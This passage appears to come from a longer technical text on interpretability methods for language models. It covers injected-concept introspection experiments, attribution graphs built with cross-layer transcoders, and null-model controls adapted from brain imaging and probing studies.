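Parvizi's patient could describe the effect of the current. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026; first released by Anthropic in October 2025) tested whether language models can do something similar. Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by recording a model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

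A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought. Zero in 100 is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is too low for chance to explain the 20% success rate.

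The model's naming of the concept is less interesting than its saying that it detects something. Adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model that has already said it detects something will tend to name bread whether or not it has any access to its own state. Lindsey makes this point too, and regards the initial "yes" as the result to explain. The same injections didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The model also didn't seem to claim detection just so that it could mention the word, because the rate was still 18% when the prompt also let it talk about a concept of its choice after answering "no".

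Another of Lindsey's experiments tests a more specific role. The researcher forces the model to answer "bread" where the word makes no sense, then asks whether it meant to. Normally the model says it was an accident. If the researcher injects the "bread" vector into the activations before the forced answer, the model more often says it meant the word, and sometimes invents a reason. Injecting another concept has less effect, and injecting the "bread" vector after the forced answer doesn't have this effect. The outcome depends on both the content and the timing of the injection. The invented reasons, however, are grounds for caution about trusting the model's explanations.

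### Detecting that something is wrong

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

Two further results suggest that detection and naming are separate. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but for injections at later layers the right concept appeared in the answer much less often. Correct names also tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then produces a guess about what it was, and that continued steering makes the right word more likely.

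Their controls also revealed a bias that Lindsey's unrelated questions might miss. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, 29% of its coherent answers claimed that it felt as though it had hands. Detection was still more common than these false claims at the better settings. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect in small models.

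In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism by which Gemma3-27B reports an injected concept. Some early features respond to the injection and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no" when asked whether there was one. Naming the concept depends on largely different components. The base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, reported an injection about as often when there was none (42%) as when there was one (40–42%).

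Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even reliable detection of injections would not establish introspection. In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so Singh et al. added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of a prompt.

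*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes the "yes" bias by asking the model *where* the injection happened. The text stays the same, and the model has to name one of ten positions or answer "none". Three models found the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The 100 test concepts came from the 300 that had done best in earlier trials, so typical concepts would probably do worse. An anomaly detector can still select the right position. Zou and colleagues count that as introspection if the report depends on the internal change, while Singh and colleagues require the model to represent something *about* its own state.

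For interpreting features, the difference matters less than the "apple" guesses do. A model's reports can't replace the tests for feature labels if the model can tell that something is unusual but often can't tell what it is. The reports also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama-70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75% to 38%, while similar information helped a smaller Qwen model.

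A version of the dormant-pathway problem also remains. An injection may produce an accurate report by a route that bypasses the state the report is supposed to describe. Researchers call this causal bypass. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals such as the activity of a single neuron. After ordinary training, the models were accurate, but they failed when the researchers changed the signal directly. Including such changes in the training fixed this failure.

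### Controls for a steering claim

**Random directions of equal size** test whether any equally large push would have the same effect. Lindsey had to make random vectors as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main experiments, before the model detected any. Even then it detected only 9 in 100. Zou and colleagues' models did worse than chance at locating random injections. But this is a weak control, because in 768 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.03 with any given direction that later layers read. Injecting a different concept at the same strength is a fairer comparison, and closer to stimulating a neighbouring patch of cortex.

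**A dose-response curve** shows whether the behaviour changes gradually before the model breaks down. Opus 4.1 usually failed to detect the injected concept at low strengths and detected it best at strengths 2 and 4, while at higher strengths the concept dominated its responses. The researcher needs the same curve for a control question, because in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* a stronger injection only increased the bias towards answering "yes".

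**Steering with both signs of $\alpha$** helps separate the effect of the direction's content from the effect of disturbing the model. Suppose a model's score for B is normally 10, and steering raises it to 16 with $+\alpha$ and to 14 with $-\alpha$. The part that depends on the sign is half the difference between the steered scores, which is 1. The average rise is 5, so most of the effect comes from disturbing the model in either direction. Lindsey found that negated concept vectors triggered detection about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and steered along the difference between them. In 23% of pairs, steering either way triggered detection, which a single "yes" direction can't explain. For some features, though, a negative value never occurs naturally and may have no clear meaning.

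Researchers should measure **side effects** separately. In one experiment, Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy a sentence word for word while a concept vector was applied to that sentence. Lederman and Mahowald counted detections only among coherent answers, and included settings in which as few as 5% of answers were coherent. At such a setting, a 50% detection rate among coherent answers would be only 2.5% of all trials, so researchers should report both rates.

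**Natural activation sizes** are probably the control that most directly tests whether the model normally works this way. Take an activation vector of length 100 with 4,096 entries. Its component along a typical direction is about $100/\sqrt{4096} \approx 1.6$, so adding a push half as long as the vector changes that component by about 32 times its usual size. Activity along a concept direction may vary more than this, so the researcher should measure $v^\top h$ on a large sample of ordinary text and keep the steered value within that range. Guo and colleagues found that typical steering changes lay almost entirely outside the space spanned by their observed activations, but each of their groups had at most eleven prompts, which span no more than ten dimensions. The researcher also has to check that the whole changed activation resembles one the model produces by itself, because a natural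 value along $v$ doesn't guarantee this. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the patch used a value that occurs on a real input, but it still set $h_2$ to 2 when every real input sets it to 0.

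## Attribution graphs as single-case studies

Steering shows how a model responds when researchers push its activations in one direction, but not which features the model normally uses to reach an answer, or in what order. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to lay out those steps for one prompt. The counterpart in neuropsychology is the single-patient study, and neuropsychologists have argued since the 1980s about what one case can show about all the others.

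Two companion papers from Anthropic introduced the current form of the method. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. To get from a graph to a claim about how Haiku behaves, a researcher has to make three inferences: from a simplified copy of the model to the real one, from one prompt to other prompts, and from hand-made groups of features to a mechanism.

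### Building a graph

Sparse autoencoders find features but don't show how a feed-forward layer turns some features into others. This is hard to trace because each feature typically involves many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem with transcoders, which predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

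Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the feed-forward layer's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real output and penalizes the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

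Putting the transcoder in place of all the feed-forward layers gives a *replacement model*. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt the researchers make a corrected copy, the *local replacement model*. They run the original model on the prompt and make three changes to the copy:

- They add **error nodes**, which supply the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's output at each layer and token.
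- They **freeze the attention patterns**, so each head gives every position the same weight as in the original run.
- They freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream.

The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture, so this match is not evidence that the transcoder is good.

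Freezing makes the direct effect of one active feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between the two. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4, and an error node contributes −0.3. The three edges are 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3, and their sum, 2.0, is the total input to "say Austin".

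Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They divide the absolute value of each edge into a node by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into that node. In the example, "Texas" accounts for $1.5/2.6 = 58\%$ of the input to "say Austin". If a "Dallas" feature accounts for 60% of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of $0.6 \times 0.58 = 0.35$. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. Because the calculation uses absolute values, influence measures how much a node matters but not whether it supports or opposes the answer.

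With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers therefore label the features from examples of text and group those with similar roles into *supernodes* by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

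In the graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features. "Capital" features promote "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin" features. The graph also has direct positive edges from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut in parallel.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested the graph by intervening on the real model, after settling the labels and groups. Suppressing the "Dallas" features lowered the activity of the "Texas" features and hardly affected "say a capital". Suppressing the "capital" features lowered "say a capital" and hardly affected "Texas". This is a double dissociation between groups of features inside the model. The answers also changed in sensible ways. With the "Dallas" features suppressed, the model named other state capitals, and with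 "say a capital" suppressed, it gave words that were not capitals.

In a further test, they made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the suppression results, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce that word. It shows that later parts of the model can use information about the state to choose the capital, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut.

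The strength of the interventions is a reason for caution. "Suppressing" a group here means setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Ameisen and colleagues say that setting features to zero often doesn't meaningfully change the model's answer. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, but the same result would follow if other routes made up for the loss. As in steering, negative values may also be far from anything the model produces by itself.

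### From the replacement model to the real one

Without error nodes or frozen attention, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model on prompts that the original completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

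The local replacement model removes these differences on the original prompt, but they can return when something changes. Suppose part of the real network computes $x^2$ and the transcoder has learned $2x + 1$. At $x = 3$, the real output is 9 and the transcoder gives 7, so the error node adds 2 to make the outputs match. If an intervention halves $x$ to 1.5, the real output falls to 2.25, but the replacement model gives $4 + 2 = 6$ because the error node stays fixed at 2.

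Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the local replacement matches the research model by making the same changes in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In a second test, over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features matter to which others, but not to the size of effects many layers away.

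Some of the agreement in such tests is automatic. The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed during an intervention, along with the feed-forward outputs up to a chosen layer, so the direct effect of feature A on feature B follows from much the same arithmetic that produced the edge. The interventions mainly test whether the effect then passes from B to a later feature C and to the answer. In the Dallas example, the new answers are therefore more informative than the fall in "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on the output as the most important check. However, the researchers usually tried several intervention layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the graph easier to confirm.

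Frozen attention causes a different problem. The graph can't show why a head attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one. It leaves out the interesting step, which is that the model attended to the name because "Aunt" came before it, as in the induction circuit. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods do better here, and that in many cases the omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

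Merging features across layers can also hide a step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", graphs from single-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph is easier to read but didn't show this reinforcement, so it has the wrong causal structure if the model does work this way.

Other groups can now make attribution graphs, since Anthropic released its tools as open source. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, published replications and extensions. *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and for a Llama model with a billion parameters. The transcoders explained 70% to 80% of the variance in the layers' outputs. The replacement score, which is the share of influence on the answer that the graph traces back to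 the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes, was about 0.8.

These figures reproduce the method's usual performance but don't show that the copies work the way the originals do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, how closely a transcoder matches each layer's output, from replacement, how closely the whole substituted model matches the original's predictions. The paper counts the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite the score's name. It argues that replacement matters because the substitute should be able to explain the behaviour on its own and respond to interventions as the original does.

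Studies of image models suggest that whether a replacement model can stand in for the original depends on how much researchers replace and what they want to explain. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier performed almost normally with transcoders in its late layers, but got worse when transcoders replaced all layers for all parts of the image. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 feed-forward layers that it studied in an image generator, without error nodes. The new pictures had the same overall composition and style as the originals, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. A graph from such a copy might explain why an object is on the left of the picture, but would be a poor basis for explaining the object's texture.

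### From one prompt to a behaviour

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as "existence proofs" and as a biased sample of what the model does. They say that even in those examples they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Caramazza took the strongest position in favour of single cases. The full title of Caramazza (1986), in *Theoretical and Methodological Considerations in Aphasia Research and Practice*, states that only single-patient studies allow valid inferences from language disorders to normal language. Silveri (2025), in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, gives the usual reason, which is that no two brain lesions are identical. A group's average may therefore describe only some of its members,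 or none.

Among the critics, Robertson et al. (1993), in *Cognitive neuropsychology is more than single-case studies*, argued that group studies are the best way to study modularity. Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, thought researchers should ask how best to form useful abstractions, rather than whether to study single cases or groups. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* objects that neuropsychologists often generalise from proof that a dissociation exists to a claim about everyone. When a clean dissociation is rare, they assume that all brains are organised alike and that few lesions hit the right spot, but it could also be that only a few people's brains are organised in a way that allows the dissociation.

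Part of this dispute disappears for prompts given to one model, because they all run through the same weights, whereas neuropsychologists have to assume universality. But a graph describes only what those weights did with one set of active features and one set of attention patterns. The model may use a different method on the next prompt, just as a person may add two numbers in their head and count on their fingers for the next two. A successful test on one prompt therefore supports the claim that the model *can* work this way, but claims about what it usually does need evidence from more prompts.

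Haiku's rhyming poems raise the same ambiguity. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line, and suppressing them changed how it wrote that line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They note that the model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words. If a researcher blames the transcoder whenever these features are not found, their absence can never count against the claim that the model always plans.

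Researchers activated "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the intended word in 70% of cases. This shows that the features can influence many poems, but not that the model normally uses them there. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a later study by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions for planning: the model has to represent the word before writing it, and this representation has to affect what it writes. Researchers can check both conditions on each poem and count how often they hold.

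An estimate of how common a mechanism is has to account for the prompts whose graphs researchers couldn't interpret. Suppose a researcher understands the graphs for 25% of a set of prompts and finds a two-step mechanism in half of those. The mechanism then occurs in at least 12.5% of all the prompts, and in as many as 87.5% if it also occurs in every prompt the researcher couldn't interpret. The estimate of one half holds only if the readable prompts are typical, and they probably aren't, since the method does badly on prompts where the important computation happens in attention.

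Averaging graphs creates the problem that Caramazza warned about. In this invented example, a model answers two kinds of question about capitals.

| | Influence of the two-step route | Influence of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about obscure cities | 80% | 0% |
| Questions about famous cities | 0% | 80% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

The averaged graph would correctly describe a model that used both routes equally on every question, but it would not describe how this model answers any of them.

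It may also be unclear which parts of two graphs correspond. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Researchers who match graphs feature by feature may miss a step that all twelve prompts share, because different features carry it out on different prompts.

Matching by activity can exaggerate the similarity instead. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs. Twenty may be too high, because an active feature need not affect the answer, and ten may be too low, because pruning removes even features that fall just below the threshold.

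Another way to pool prompts is to study the fixed weights between features. The difficulty is that two features may have a large weight between them and never be active together, so the connection has no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply the fixed weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how active $i$ is when $j$ is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{pooled}} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}.$$

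This removes many meaningless connections, but it can also remove important ones. If feature $i$ always prevents $j$ from becoming active, $a_i a_j$ is always zero and so is the pooled weight. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, which seems to be part of how the model decides whether to answer a question.

Schwartz and Dell (2010), in *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology*, recommend case series as a middle way between single cases and averages. Researchers give many patients the same tests, keep the individual scores and study how they vary. For example, if one patient makes mostly errors of meaning when naming pictures and another produces mostly nonwords, the two would suggest separate mechanisms. But in a series of 21 patients, much of this difference depended on severity, with errors of meaning in mild cases and many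 nonwords in severe ones. In a later, larger series, some patients named pictures badly but produced far fewer nonwords than their severity predicted, so severity couldn't be the whole explanation.

Researchers could do the same with attribution graphs. They might take 200 questions like the one about Dallas, suppress the features for the state in each, and record how much the answer changes. They could then plot this effect against how often the city and the capital occur together in ordinary text. If the model relies more on the shortcut for familiar pairs, the effect should shrink as the pairs become more common. Neither a single graph nor an average across the questions would show this trend.

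### From groups of features to a mechanism

The simplified diagrams depend on decisions people make for each prompt. When the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them because only the initial D matters here. On a prompt about digital cameras, the differences between the features might matter. The researchers also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

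Some groups are quite mixed. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example responds to law and government in Texas. In a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "Michael Jordan" group includes features for other celebrities and one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The researchers included them because they seemed to play the same role on that prompt. This may be correct, but the label "Michael Jordan" then describes the group's supposed role rather than its members.

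The number of features researchers put in each group also affects how important each step looks. In the acronym example, the group for saying a word that begins with D has six features, while the group for saying a word whose second letter is A has one. Suppressing that one feature at the standard strength had little effect on the answer, but suppressing it five times as strongly had a noticeable effect.

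Arithmetic is a rare domain in which researchers can check feature labels against complete data. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that they had made many mistakes when labelling the same features from examples of text. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when the correct label was "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 37 + 58. There is no complete list of cases for features that represent refusals or harmful requests, so similar mistakes would be much harder to find.

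The more precise label also led to a good test of generality. The same feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations. In the citations, the model had to add the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature in one citation with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the label implies.

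*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examined what SAE features do, not only when they are active, by using the model's weights to calculate which words each feature makes more likely. In two Gemma models, only about a quarter of features promoted a coherent set of words. In 88% to 100% of pairs, ablating one of these features affected its most strongly associated word more than ablating a comparable feature from the same layer did. Other features may help direct attention, a role that a graph with frozen attention can't show.

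*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes grouping features automatically to save labour. This would make it easier to apply the same rule to many prompts, but a consistent rule can still group the wrong features together. One check is to split a group at random and suppress each half separately, adjusting the strengths so that the halves have equal direct effects. If the "Texas" features work as a unit, suppressing either half should push the answer away from "Austin" and towards other capitals. If only one half has this effect, the group contains features with different roles.

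## False positives and the choice of null model

Outside arithmetic, researchers rarely have complete data for checking a claim about a network, so they need another way to find out how often their methods give a convincing result by accident. Brain imagers learned the need for this from three well-known failures.

### A dead salmon, circular selection and inflated clusters

A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the standard analysis runs a separate test on each one. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) applied this analysis to a dead salmon. The researchers showed the salmon 15 photographs of people in social situations, asked it what emotion each person was feeling, and compared the signal during this task with the signal at rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed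 a threshold of p < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

By chance alone, 8,064 tests at this threshold should produce about eight false positives. Researchers can control the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false positive. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the desired error rate by the number of tests, so a 5% rate would require p < 0.000006 for each voxel. Researchers can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all positives. When Bennett and colleagues controlled either rate, no voxel passed, even at a lenient 25%.

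A correction of this kind doesn't fix the error that Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, described. They had noticed correlations between brain activity and personality that seemed too high to be possible. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams, for example, had reported a correlation of 0.88 between people's distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate. Measurement noise limits how high such a correlation should be:

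$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}.$$

Personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and brain scans rarely have one above 0.7, so even a perfect relationship between personality and brain activity should give a measured correlation of only about 0.75. Vul and colleagues asked researchers how they had calculated the correlations they reported. In 28 of 53 studies, the researchers had first picked out voxels that correlated strongly with the personality measure, then reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data.

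Suppose a study has 10 people and 10,000 voxels that contain only noise. With so few people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.72 to be significant at the 1% level in a one-sided test. About 100 voxels will pass by chance, and their average correlation must be above 0.72 because the researcher has excluded every voxel below that threshold. In a second scan of the same people, the average for those voxels would be about zero. A Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 0.96. That would exclude nearly all the noise, but any real correlation that passed would be even more exaggerated. Researchers can avoid this exaggeration by selecting the voxels with half of the data and measuring the correlation with the other half.

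In the third failure, researchers did correct for the number of tests, but the correction relied on a false assumption. The Bonferroni correction is too strict for most scans because neighbouring voxels tend to be active together. As *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains, researchers often test clusters of adjacent active voxels instead, since a large cluster is less likely to arise by chance than a single voxel. The software needs a mathematical model of the noise to calculate how much less likely.

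*Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested the null model used in brain-imaging software on real scans of people who were resting. Its 3 million analyses treated these people as if they had been performing tasks, so any effect found was a false positive. The false positive rate was supposed to be 5%. Tests of single voxels stayed below that, but tests of clusters exceeded it, mainly because the correlations between neighbouring voxels didn't have the shape the software assumed.

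*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replies that cluster tests fail only when researchers include weakly active voxels in clusters. In *Errata for Cluster failure*, Eklund and colleagues also narrowed their conclusion to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results.

### Choosing components and testing them on the same prompts

In networks, this circular error can exaggerate a single deficit as easily as a dissociation. Suppose none of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matters for a task, and each measured ablation effect is noise with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The largest of the 144 effects will be about 2.6 points on average. That effect would look highly significant if the head were tested alone on the same prompts, but its expected value on new prompts is zero.

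Comparing the chosen head with random heads on the same prompts doesn't rule out a false positive. The random heads will have an average effect near zero because nobody picked them for a large effect. A fair control would repeat the search on a system without the mechanism and compare the head it finds with the chosen one. Testing the chosen head on new prompts is usually easier. AlKhamissi and colleagues, for instance, chose their "language network" with one set of texts and measured the damage on others.

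Standard formulas for p-values often assume independent observations, but tokens from one passage, or prompts from one template, resemble each other. Researchers can avoid that assumption by running the full analysis where they know there is no effect to find, as Eklund and colleagues did for cluster tests.

### Probes on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes random networks for this purpose. Suppose a probe reads some property from a trained network with accuracy $T_{\text{obs}}$. The researcher makes $B$ copies of the network with new random weights, trains a probe on each copy, and records its accuracy $T_{\text{null}}^{(b)}$. The p-value is

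$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, then $\hat{p} = (3+1)/(100+1) \approx 0.04$. The added 1s count the trained network as a member of the group. If training made no difference, that network would be equally likely to have any rank among the 101, so it would come first about 1% of the time. With $B$ random copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100.

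The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the sentiment task, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over each text. The probe on trained BERT did far better than guessing in every layer, but it did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies of BERT in any layer.

A random network probably passes this test because it still gives each word its own vector. The average of these vectors over a text holds some information about which words the text contains, so a probe can learn to associate "terrible" with negative sentiment. This result doesn't show that BERT has no representation of sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, and texts whose sentiment depends on word order might show a clearer difference.

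For parts of speech, only the middle layers still had a significant advantage, and it was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common answer. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes directly from the words. The useful measure is therefore how much the trained network adds to what a random one provides.

The **geography** task came from Gurnee and Tegmark, who had looked for signs that language models contain a map of the world. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the token vectors that enter the first layer. From the embeddings alone, the probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates ($R^2 \approx 0.45$). Random layers lowered $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the end of the network. Trained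 layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was clearly significant in the final layers.

Most of the apparent map was therefore already in the embeddings, before the first layer. Training produces the embeddings, so the model did learn something about geography, but an $R^2$ of 0.45 is not evidence that its layers compute a place's location.

Testing every layer brings back the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires $p \le 0.0042$, which no result can reach with 100 random copies. The researcher could make 239 copies, but it is simpler to compare only the best layer's accuracy from each network. This requires a single test and selects the best layer in the same way for the trained and random networks.

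### What each null model rules out

Each null model preserves some properties of the trained network and destroys others, so beating it rules out a different explanation.

| Null model | What it preserves | Explanation ruled out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the texts | The probe has fitted noise |
| All weights random | The texts and the architecture | Any network of this design would pass the information on |
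| Random layers, trained embeddings | The learned token vectors | The embeddings already contain the result |
| One random block | The rest of the trained network | The result doesn't depend on that block |
| Randomly rotated activations | Everything a linear probe can read | Individual neurons have no special role |
| Partly trained network | The architecture and early learning | The result was already there early in training |

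A test against the wrong null model can be uninformative. A sentiment probe on a randomly initialized BERT would easily outperform one trained on shuffled labels, even though the model has learned nothing, because its activations still contain information about the words. Rotating the activations leaves a linear probe's accuracy unchanged, so rotated activations can serve as a null model for claims about single neurons but not for claims about what a linear probe can decode.

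### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Features with convincing labels also turn up in random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the label whether the feature fired on those tokens.

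In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance in a control where every token entered the trained model as fresh random noise, so generous scoring alone doesn't explain the overlap. The random networks' features do follow patterns, but usually very simple ones that are easy to label. For example, one feature fired on "trainers" and another on "papers".

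Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the networks. Let $p_i$ be the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $i$, taken over its strongest examples. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A feature that fires only on "papers" has a token entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed lower in random ones. The noise control also had high entropy, but only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average label scores fail to show anything extra that SAEs find in trained models.

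Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. In two strict baselines, they fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a looser baseline, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

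Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but most of the close matches come from the looser baseline. That baseline had a label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a trained SAE, and reconstructed 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. But its directions are far from random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given target, so this baseline can still learn a lot.

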